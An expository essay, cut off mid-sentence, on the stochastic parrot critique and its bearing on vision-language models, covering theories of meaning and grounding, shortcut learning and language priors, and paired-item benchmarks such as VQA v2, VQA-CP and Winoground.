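# The stochastic parrot critique of multimodal models, and the tests that separate understanding from shortcuts

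## The critique, vision-language models and shortcuts

The stochastic parrot critique is the argument that language models produce fluent sentences by recombining patterns of words, without understanding language, and that readers supply the meaning. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict a piece of text from the pieces around it. The critique dates from 2021, when the best-known language models accepted only text. Many leading models now accept pictures too. A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so a user can supply a photograph of a kitchen and ask how many cups are on the table.

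Pictures matter to the critique because they may supply a connection between words and things that text lacks. They also let experimenters test whether the answer to a question about a photograph comes from the photograph, as it should. Experimenters can remove, swap or alter the photograph and see whether the answer changes.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper concerns the problems with ever larger language models: the energy they consume, training data too vast to document, and the prejudices they pick up from the web. The paper defines a language model narrowly, as a system trained to predict strings, which assigns a likelihood to a token (a character, a word or another short string) given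 the text around it. The sentence that made the paper famous describes such a system as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and without reference to meaning. Form is the observable shape of language, such as strings of characters, as opposed to what the language is about.

Bender and colleagues gave several reasons for this description, which call for different kinds of evidence. They argued on theoretical grounds, as Bender had earlier with Alexander Koller, that a language pairs forms with meanings, while the training data contain only forms. They also argued that people who talk to each other have intentions and keep track of what the listener knows and believes, whereas nothing in a language model's training involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

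The critique's remaining argument rests on experiments. Language models had scored well on tests of language understanding, but researchers then removed what the paper calls spurious cues from the test items and showed how much the scores had depended on them. Bender and colleagues concluded that no actual language understanding was taking place. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because such experiments show only how particular models passed particular tests, and another model might pass the same test in another way. But this is the part of the critique that new experiments can confirm or overturn, and it applies directly to models that take images as input.

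### How the phrase spread

A common objection to the critique is that "parrot" suggests copying, but language models produce sentences nobody has written before. In an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender answered that "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase already allows for output that differs from the training text. Bender also said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which presumably has an inner life. The stochastic parrot passage had felt risky in late 2020, Bender said, because most people then used language models as components of larger systems, for instance to choose the most likely wording in automatic transcription, and seldom to write text.

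Chatbots changed that, and the phrase spread with them. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society (2024) announced that "stochastic parrot" had won its vote for AI-related word of the year, beating "ChatGPT" by 147 to 130 in a run-off. The society defined it as a large language model that generates plausible text "without having any understanding". This definition rules out understanding of every kind, whereas the paper had claimed only that systems trained on text do not understand language. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", and according to Bender, others used the phrase as an insult, first to the models and then to people.

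By 2026 even sympathetic readers had trouble saying what the phrase "stochastic parrot" asserted. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) went through the original passage line by line and admitted to growing confusion about how the paper's claims differ from what people say about them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven distinct claims under the name. One is that a language model is merely a table of how often one word follows others, which the post considers refuted. Another is that a language model cannot take responsibility for its output, which no advance in engineering would refute. A reader objected in the comments that the 2021 paper never made the first of these claims, and the paper's history of the field supports this objection, since it separates word-counting models from later neural ones. The post also reports a later clarification by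 Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, that "AI systems", the larger products built around language models, do not count as stochastic parrots.

### How a picture enters a language model

A typical vision-language model first runs the picture through an image encoder, which cuts it into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. A 336-by-336-pixel picture cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576. Information passes between patches inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of yellow peel can also reflect that the patch is part of a banana.

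The language model takes one vector as input for each token of text. A connecting component, sometimes just a single matrix multiplication, converts the encoder's vectors into the same format. The language model then processes the picture vectors and the question's vectors as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some developers instead feed the picture vectors into the model's inner layers, and others train one network on patches and text from the start.

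During training, developers run the model on pictures with accompanying text and adjust its parameters so that the correct next token becomes more probable. In symbols, they minimise the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, v₁, …, vₙ)

where the w's are the tokens of the text and the v's are the picture vectors. The formula rewards a high probability for the right token. It contains no term for the route by which the model arrives at that probability. If the text asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" can become probable because of the patches or because of the word "banana". What the wording of a question alone makes the likely answer is its language prior.

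Training pushes a model to use the picture, but the push gets weaker as the language prior gets stronger. Suppose that 90% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the rest are green. A model that divides its probability evenly between the two colours has an average loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). A model that ignores the pictures but has learned the proportions gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 every time, which lowers the loss to 0.33. Using the pictures can therefore reduce the loss by at most another 0.33. If 99% of the bananas were yellow, using the pictures could reduce the loss of a model that had learned the proportions by only 0.06.

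Developers now often add a later training stage that rewards correct final answers to whole problems. This changes what the model learns to produce, but it places no new limit on how the model reaches an answer unless the developers also grade the steps.

### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard vocabulary. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. Shortcuts exploit what are usually called spurious correlations, which are regularities in the data that predict the answer without being what the question is about. Because these correlations are properties of the data, a dataset can contain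 one that a given model never uses.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the right one. Which rule a network learns also depends on the type of network. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, could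 not have used position as a shortcut.

Researchers usually collect one set of examples and split it at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test data then follow the same distribution as the training data, so every spurious correlation in the training part reappears in the test part, and a shortcut scores as well as the intended rule. Out-of-distribution test data differ from the training data in some systematic way, as the pictures with moved shapes did. Only such data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, and only if the difference breaks the correlation that the model relies on. Moving the shapes exposes a rule based on position, but a rule based on counting white pixels would still work after the move, and detecting it requires changing the shapes' size.

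Natural photographs contain many such correlations. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also cite a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, and others that produce plausible captions for pictures they never processed. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats in one experiment seemed to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze, but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

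Geirhos and colleagues judged that larger datasets do not remove shortcut opportunities, because even a billion photographs would still show grazing cows on grass. They wrote this before current vision-language models existed, so new tests are needed to show whether those models take shortcuts. Their definition of a shortcut also depends on which rule counts as the intended one, which they concede is subjective. An experimenter must therefore decide what a question is meant to measure before calling anything a shortcut.

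### A worked example: the colour of bananas

Suppose a benchmark asks for the colour of the banana in each of 100 pictures, 90 with a yellow banana and 10 with a green one. One program, the colour reader, identifies the colour from the picture and is right 90% of the time for either colour. Another, the constant program, answers "yellow" whatever the picture shows. The colour reader gets 81 of the yellow bananas and 9 of the green ones right, for a total of 90. The constant program gets all 90 yellow bananas right and none of the green ones, so its total is also 90.

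If the mix changes to 50 yellow bananas and 50 green, the colour reader gets 45 of each right and still scores 90%. The constant program scores 50%, which is chance level, the accuracy of random guessing between two options. Accuracy on the original benchmark could not distinguish the two programs. Breaking down the original results by colour would have done so, because the colour reader got 9 of the 10 green bananas right and the constant program got none, but an experimenter has to suspect a regularity to know which breakdown to make.

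A blind test requires less foresight from the experimenter, who scores the model on the same questions with the pictures removed. The visual gain is the model's accuracy with the pictures minus its accuracy without them. The constant program has a visual gain of zero on any set of questions. The colour reader's visual gain depends on whether, without a picture, it guesses at random between the two colours or falls back on the language prior and answers "yellow". The table gives the expected percentages.

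| Program | 90 yellow, 10 green: with picture / without / visual gain | 50 yellow, 50 green: with picture / without / visual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour reader, guesses at random when blind | 90 / 50 / 40 | 90 / 50 / 40 |
| Colour reader, answers "yellow" when blind | 90 / 90 / 0 | 90 / 50 / 40 |
| Constant "yellow" | 90 / 90 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |

The program in the middle row uses every picture it gets, yet its visual gain on the original benchmark is zero. High accuracy in a blind test therefore shows that the questions can be answered without the pictures, but not that the model ignored the pictures when it had them. To test for that, the experimenter needs questions on which the picture and the prior give different answers often enough to affect the score, as they do in the balanced set.

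Relying on the prior can be reasonable. On the original benchmark, the colour reader reports green 18 times, for 9 green bananas and for 9 yellow ones that it has misread. A report of green is therefore right only half the time, and even a program that weighed each report against the known proportions could not beat 90%. People also rely on context when they see poorly. But it is a mistake to treat the 90% as a measure of colour vision.

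### What "understanding" can mean

Writers on the stochastic parrot use "understand" in several senses, and whether it is right to say that the colour reader understands the question and the constant program does not depends on which sense is meant.

For Bender, language use involves someone who means something by it and can answer for it. Salvaggio reads "stochastic parrot" in much the same way, as a name for systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. The colour reader fails this standard and would still fail it at 100% accuracy, so benchmark scores are irrelevant here. Other writers ask whether the model has an internal state that corresponds to the colour of the banana, and whether that state produces the answer. Experimenters have to examine the model's internals to find out, because two programs can produce identical answers by different processes.

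In a more modest sense, which concerns only behaviour, a model understands a kind of question if its answers follow what the picture shows and stay correct when the usual correlations no longer hold. The colour reader passes, within its 90%, and the constant program fails. Most of the experiments on vision-language models test for this kind of understanding, and a good result does not settle any question about intention or accountability.

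Another sense of "understanding" is grounding, the connection between words and things outside language. A reader of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complained that the post's list of seven claims had left it out, although many critics thought a link to something in the physical world was exactly what a model trained on text lacked. Adding pictures bears most obviously on this sense, since the colour reader, unlike a program that has only ever processed the word "yellow", responds to light that came off a banana.

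## Whether pictures supply the meaning that text lacks

The theoretical part of the stochastic parrot critique is older than the phrase. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text its developers collect. The argument depends on something missing from the training data, so how strongly it applies to a vision-language model depends on whether pictures supply what is missing.

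### The argument from form alone

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where an intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking. In their notation,

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I contains every possible pairing of them. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish that the listener open a window, but not with the wish to know the time. Under this definition, understanding an expression means working out i from e.

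Intents concern something outside language, either physical or abstract, such as a bank account, a computer file or an imaginary world. Bender and Koller distinguish an intent from a conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes every time someone uses it. The conventional meaning of "it's cold in here" is about temperature, but a speaker may say it to get a window closed. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meanings. These also concern something outside language, because there must be some way to check them against a model of the world. A listener reconstructs the conventional meaning, then infers the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

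The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only expressions.
- Expressions alone do not carry enough signal for a learner to recover their relation to something else.
- Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

The opening premise is a definition. The premise about training data is true by stipulation, since Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings. Which systems the term covers remains open. The premise about the missing signal is a substantial claim, and they support it mainly with thought experiments.

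### The octopus

In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never visited the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

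Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it repeats the kind of thing B used to say to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

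The story includes both a claim that the octopus does not know what "coconut" refers to and a prediction that its answers will show this ignorance. The prediction has failed for questions like those in the story. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible replies to requests such as the one about the catapult. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a blog post attacking the whole critique, Gyges adds the case of an early GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, that described a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer placed the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top of them.

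Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people constantly form new intents. But this assumes that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning, and a model that generalises needs no such list. Bender and Koller also claimed, more cautiously, that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose any system trained only on form. Passing any number of tests can't refute this claim, because a more sensitive test might still expose the system.

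The claim about reference could still hold even though the prediction failed. Bender and Koller showed how when they discussed programs that learn to translate without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. They wrote that if such programs matched the accuracy of ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If someone always chooses the second interpretation, no evidence about performance can count against the claim.

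### How much text leaves undetermined

Bender and Koller also imagined a learner trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, then asked questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They called the test patently unfair because nothing in the training data connects the words to the photographs.

A smaller case shows that such a learner has some evidence for matching words to pictures. Suppose it has three words, "red", "orange" and "yellow", and can distinguish the three colours in photographs. There are six ways to pair the words with the colours. People use colour words in patterns that partly reflect how similar the colours are, so the text may show that "orange" belongs between the other two words. If the photographs also show which colour lies between the other two, the only pairings left are the correct one and one with red and yellow swapped. A single captioned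 picture of a tomato is enough to tell which is correct. With ten colours in a row there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, and knowing the order again reduces them to two.

Real vocabularies are much less tidy, so experiments are needed to show how far text and unlabelled pictures narrow down the pairing. Some evidence suggests that the structure in text is useful once a model has a few known pairings. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical colour codes, and the model then did well at giving the codes for other colour words. They also cite Merullo and colleagues (2023), who connected a vision model to a language model by training only a linear map between them, which was often enough to produce accurate captions.

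Researchers have tried to match pictures with text without any labelled pairs, which is close to the task that Bender and Koller considered unfair. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this has worked in restricted settings, such as picture collections with 100 categories, but does not scale to realistic data. The premise about the missing signal is therefore too strong in principle, though it may be nearly right about fine distinctions.

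### What a captioned picture adds

Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems that get only text. They wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning if some kind of grounding data accompanied the linguistic form, "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data." One approach they mentioned was text paired with photographs. Another was recorded dialogue that also shows where the speakers looked or whether they understood each other.

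A captioned photograph supplies part of what the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller wrote that the octopus could not pick out the referent of a word from a set of objects. A vision-language model can find the coconut in a photograph when asked. Their paper also lists answering questions about things in pictures among the abilities of a system that has learned the meaning of a human language. But a correct answer is evidence of this ability only if the model got it from the picture and not from the language prior.

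The words "to the extent" also matter, because a photograph shows a scene but not why someone wrote about it. An estate agent and a tenant with a damp problem might photograph the same kitchen. The agent's caption might read "bright south-facing room" and the tenant's "this is the wall I told you about". The picture helps a model connect "wall" with walls, which is a large part of conventional meaning. But it contains little about what the tenant wants the landlord to do, which the model has to infer from the text and from whatever it has learned about tenants.

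Bender and Koller's account of how children learn suggests that pictures with words may not be enough to teach meaning. They cite an observation that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and an experiment in which English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television. Television combines speech with pictures, but it lacks a person who attends to the same thing as the child and responds. However, this evidence is about children, and a model trained on vastly more captions than any child hears might not need such a person.

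In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender conceded that models trained on images and text arguably meet the 2020 definition, but only "in an extremely thin way". Readers still project meaning onto the output. Bender also said that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis.

Bender and Koller could argue that the data for a model trained only on text lacked something. With this concession, the critique of a model trained on pictures relies mostly on the absence of anyone who means something by the output, and adding data may not change that. Bender made a similar point about people in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, in response to the retort that humans are stochastic parrots too. Bender said that people do reuse each other's phrases, but they do it with communicative intent and because the phrases are meaningful to them.

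Evidence still matters if the phrase "without reference to meaning" is a description, because descriptions can be inaccurate. If the phrase describes how a model produces its answers, it fits poorly when those answers depend on what a photograph shows. But it may fit every vision-language model, however well the model performs, if it means only that no one intends the answers.

Mitchell, Bender's co-author on the 2021 paper, gave the phrase a different purpose in a March 2026 post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell defended it as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people treat AI as human. The LessWrong author agreed that this is a real problem but doubted that the phrase was meant to address it, since the 2021 paper raises the danger in a separate, later paragraph. Such a warning can be useful whether or not pictures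 give a model access to meaning. People might well be more inclined to humanise a chatbot that can discuss their holiday photographs.

### A dilemma and a charge of circularity

Gyges argues that, under the 2021 paper's narrow definition of a language model, the critique covers a kind of system that has not been state of the art for years. Gyges compares this to proving that telegraphs cannot carry video and concluding that television is impossible. In public debate, critics often apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to models trained on pictures, but Gyges argues that this goes beyond the critique's premises.

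The case extends beyond pictures, because developers now also train models against the results of running code, against automatic proof checkers and against human ratings. Bender and Koller had allowed that tests included with computer code, which state what a program should output for a given input, could provide "partial grounding" for a learner equipped to interpret them. Because running the code provides the real outputs, Gyges argues that current models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own criterion. Gyges adds that the critique was already out of date when it appeared. Researchers were training captioning systems on images and text in 2015, and OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, two months before the 2021 paper came out.

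The first half of the dilemma succeeds against anyone who cites Bender and Koller's 2020 argument as proof that a vision-language model cannot learn meaning. That reading contradicts their paper, which says that a system with grounding data could conceivably learn some meaning, depending on what the data represent. The second half supports a weaker conclusion than Gyges draws. Gyges takes the paper's statement to mean that current models have exactly the grounding it required. Access to the right data makes learning meaning possible, but a model may still learn a shortcut instead.

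Gyges also calls Bender and Koller's definition of meaning circular. They define meaning as a relation to something outside language, observe that the training data are linguistic, and conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from such data. Gyges says no observation could falsify this conclusion, because it follows from the definitions. Other theories define meaning differently. In distributional theories, the patterns in which people use a word make up at least part of its meaning, and a language model learns exactly those patterns. In functional theories, meaning depends on the role an expression plays in inference and action. Much language is also about other language, as when a lawyer interprets a statute, and people learn ideas such as habeas corpus almost entirely through words.

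Bender and Koller anticipated part of this objection. They answered that their definition was as general as they could make it, and that any account which ignores the link between language and everything else leaves out what language is for. An experiment cannot decide between these definitions. But Gyges is wrong to call the whole argument true by definition, because the premise about the missing signal is an empirical claim. The colour example shows that a learner can sometimes recover much of a relation from the structure of its two sides, but it doesn't show whether a learner can do so for a whole language.

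Bender and Koller's definition of understanding also leaves more room for machines than either side tends to notice. It requires recovering the speaker's intent, which a program might do without having intentions of its own. If someone photographs an open fridge and asks "what can I make?", an experimenter can check whether the model suggests a meal that uses the food in the picture. That check doesn't show whether the model means anything by its reply.

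### Whether reference needs pictures

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about what makes a word or an internal state refer to something, which is a narrower question than what understanding is. In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how the symbols inside a computer program could refer to anything, except through the people who interpret them. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese has a similar problem, because each definition leads only to more Chinese characters and never to the things they refer to.

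Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, accepts that most words can connect to the world indirectly, through definitions. A learner who started with a grounded set of around 1,000 words could learn all the others in a dictionary this way. But those 1,000 need a direct connection, which for Harnad means the ability to recognise and manipulate the things they refer to. A blind person can learn about colour from what other people say because enough of the blind person's other words already have such a connection.

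Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that grounding requires the capacity to act as well as to sense. Harnad's standard is a robot that no one could distinguish from a person in either speech or physical action. This standard can at least be tested, but pictures bring a model only part of the way towards it, because a vision-language model can do some of the required recognition but cannot manipulate objects.

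Other philosophers deny that reference requires direct contact with the thing referred to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), start from the view that a name refers through the history of its use. Someone who has only overheard a mathematician's name can use it to ask about that mathematician, even with no true beliefs about the person. The strings in a language model's training data also have such histories, and they argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. If they are right, a model trained only on text does not need pictures to connect its words to the world.

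Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by another route. They separate five things that people call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with the thing it is about |
| Sensorimotor | A word with sensory or motor representations in the same system |
| Relational | A word with other words |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of words with another's |
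| Epistemic | A word with information in a store of knowledge |

They argue that only referential grounding connects words to the world rather than to other representations. Linking the word "football" to an image of a football connects two representations, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a football. A structural match is not enough either, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. By this reasoning, even a perfect solution to the colour puzzle would not by itself make "red" refer to red.

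They propose two conditions for reference. A state inside the system must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire, and must have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. This history explains how a representation can be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire is not a misrepresentation.

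Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can satisfy the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people know about enriched uranium only through other people's words, and their thoughts are still about uranium. Later training that rewards true answers can satisfy the condition about history. To show that rich sensory data do not guarantee reference, they imagine a network trained to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would have the tightest possible links between words and sensations, but it would still be predicting the next piece of a recording. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they conclude that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in pixels needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They consider recent robot models,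 such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more promising because their training connects what the robot perceives with whether its actions succeed.

Harnad replied that Coelho Mollo and Millière had missed the difference between direct and indirect grounding, since no training history gives a text-only model the ability to pick up an apple. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, raised a simpler objection. Engineers tune the controller in an industrial heater so that its internal states guide successful behaviour, and if that is enough for reference, many simple devices refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept some of this, because they do not claim that a system whose states refer to things understands anything. But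 if many simple devices qualify, it matters less to the stochastic parrot debate that a vision-language model does too.

Their criterion implies that pictures could ground some of a model's words but not others, which experimenters could investigate. Training does little to make a model use pictures where the language prior is strong, and so may not select for an internal state that tracks the colour of bananas. Yet the same model might have states that refer to the colours of cars, which vary. Experimenters may therefore have to test each kind of word separately.

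### Whether models of text and of pictures converge

Gyges also relies on evidence about models trained on text alone. Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as models improve, their internal representations (the vectors they compute for inputs) converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. Gyges argues that if text-only models learned only surface patterns, there would be no reason for their representations to resemble those of a vision model.

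Huh and colleagues measured the resemblance by comparing neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture they found the ten others whose vectors, according to a vision model, were closest to it. They did the same for the captions with a language model and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. In symbols, the score for item i is

sᵢ = |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbours and k is their size, here 10. The overall score is the average over all items. It is 1 if the two models always agree, and random choice would give about 10/1,024, or 0.01.

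Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with a vision model called DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLlama. The score was 0.135, which means the two lists shared on average only between one and two of their ten neighbours, though this is about 14 times chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, they explain, two models may agree only because no better match is available. If the collection contains a single other car, both will choose it. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

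Sharing exact neighbours among millions is a hard test, and 0.008 is still far above chance in a collection of that size. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, kept their level of agreement as the collection grew, so its size cannot explain the whole drop. Agreement between pictures and text also held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at one hundredth of the collection's size as it grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Neither richer captions nor stronger language models closed the gap. Huh and colleagues had reported that better language models agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off in recent language models.

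Gröger and colleagues raised a different objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. They therefore compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the data so that items no longer matched. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in similarity with model size then largely disappeared for measures that compare whole sets of representations. The growth remained for measures that compare neighbours, although the models did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the remaining agreement is local, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand items still reflect broad categories.

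The remaining agreement is enough to refute the idea that a text-only model's representations have no systematic relation to the world beyond text. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who had already granted that such representations capture similarity of meaning and called this a weak reflection of meaning itself. Closer agreement would not establish reference either, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a matching structure is not enough. The comparison also involves two models trained separately, so it cannot show whether a single vision-language model, given a photograph of a green banana, will base its answer on the photograph or on the word "banana".

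## Paired test items: balanced questions and swapped captions

An experimenter can test whether a model's answer depends on the photograph by asking the same question about two photographs that call for different answers. Researchers adopted this design after discovering how well programs could answer an early benchmark's questions without any photographs.

### Questions that programs could answer without the picture

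*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large benchmark for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. It has 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Online workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot" by asking something a person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question, and a program's answer earned full marks if it matched at least three of theirs.

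| Who or what answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A program that always answers "yes" | 29.66% |
| A program that gives the commonest answer for the question's opening words | 37.54% |
| People, without the picture | 40.81% |
| A neural network, without the picture | 50.39% |
| A neural network, with the picture | 57.75% |
| People, with the picture | 83.30% |

The network trained with pictures scored only about seven points higher than the one trained without them. This is not a blind test, because the two networks were trained separately. The network without pictures also beat people without pictures by almost ten points, although they answered different portions of the test. The network had learned how often each answer occurs in this benchmark, while the people had only general knowledge to go on.

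Some of those frequencies are very uneven. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on them. "Yes" is so often correct because the workers could see the picture when they wrote their questions, and people seldom ask about an object, such as a clock tower, that isn't there.

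### Balanced pairs

The answers need to vary for each question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole benchmark would not have solved the problem, because in the original data the answer is "yes" for 98% of questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". *Yin and Yang* (2015) varied the answers to yes/no questions about clipart scenes by asking workers to edit a scene until the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues considered such editing impossible with photographs, so for each question they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original. The workers picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting benchmark, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of question and picture.

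Suppose the question is "Is the man standing?" and the correct answer is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. A program that ignores the pictures and always gives the same answer to the same question gets one of the two right. It scores 50% when each answer is scored separately, but 0% when a point requires both answers to be right. Random guessing scores 25% under the second rule, because two independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time. The colour reader from the banana example, which is right 90% of the time for either colour, would get both members of a pair right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

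Networks trained on the original questions did worse on the balanced ones. The question-only network's accuracy fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and that of MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Training on the balanced data raised MCB's accuracy to 59.14%, partly because the balanced set had about twice as many examples.

Scores by pair were much lower. Another network, HieCoAtt, got both items right in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. It was right on about 50% of single items, so if its successes had been independent, it would have got both right in about 25% of pairs. This comparison is rough, since the item score includes partial credit and some unpaired questions. But it suggests that when the network was right about one picture, it tended to be wrong about the other, as happens when a program repeats its answer. After training on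 balanced data, it got both items right in 17.7% of pairs.

VQA v2 has gaps where the language prior is strongest. For 22% of the original questions, workers could not find a photograph with a different answer among the 24 they were shown. Goyal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?", which needs a picture of a banana that isn't yellow. Experimenters can now fill such gaps by altering pictures. Some of the completed pairs are also flawed. In about 9% of cases, a new group of workers gave the same answer for both photographs, so those pairs don't test whether a model uses the image.

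### Changed answer frequencies

Even in VQA v2, the training and test questions had similar answer frequencies, so a network could still improve its score by learning which answers were common. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) made the frequencies differ. They grouped questions by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if both answers were "white", but a question about a black dog went into a different group. They assigned each whole group to either the training data or the test data. In one version of the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Nearly all the test answers also occur in the training data, so a network could have learned what black things look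 like from other questions.

On the version made from VQA v2, the question-only network scored 15.95%, compared with 43.01% on the ordinary split. MCB fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, and scored 41.01% on yes/no questions. A network that was merely bad at interpreting pictures would have scored about 50% on those questions by guessing, so the frequencies MCB had learned must have misled it.

VQA-CP has a loophole because no combination of a question's opening words and its answer occurs in both the training and test sets. If the training answers to a certain kind of question were all "yes", a program could safely guess "no" in the test without seeing any pictures. A high score is therefore good evidence of understanding only if neither the network nor its developers have exploited this pattern.

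### Winoground: two pictures and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions as well as pictures. Each of its 400 items consists of two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A program that treats a caption as a bag of words, or unordered collection, cannot tell them apart.

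The model under test gives every combination of caption C and picture I a score s(C, I) for how well they match. C₀ belongs with I₀, and C₁ with I₁. Three measures follow:

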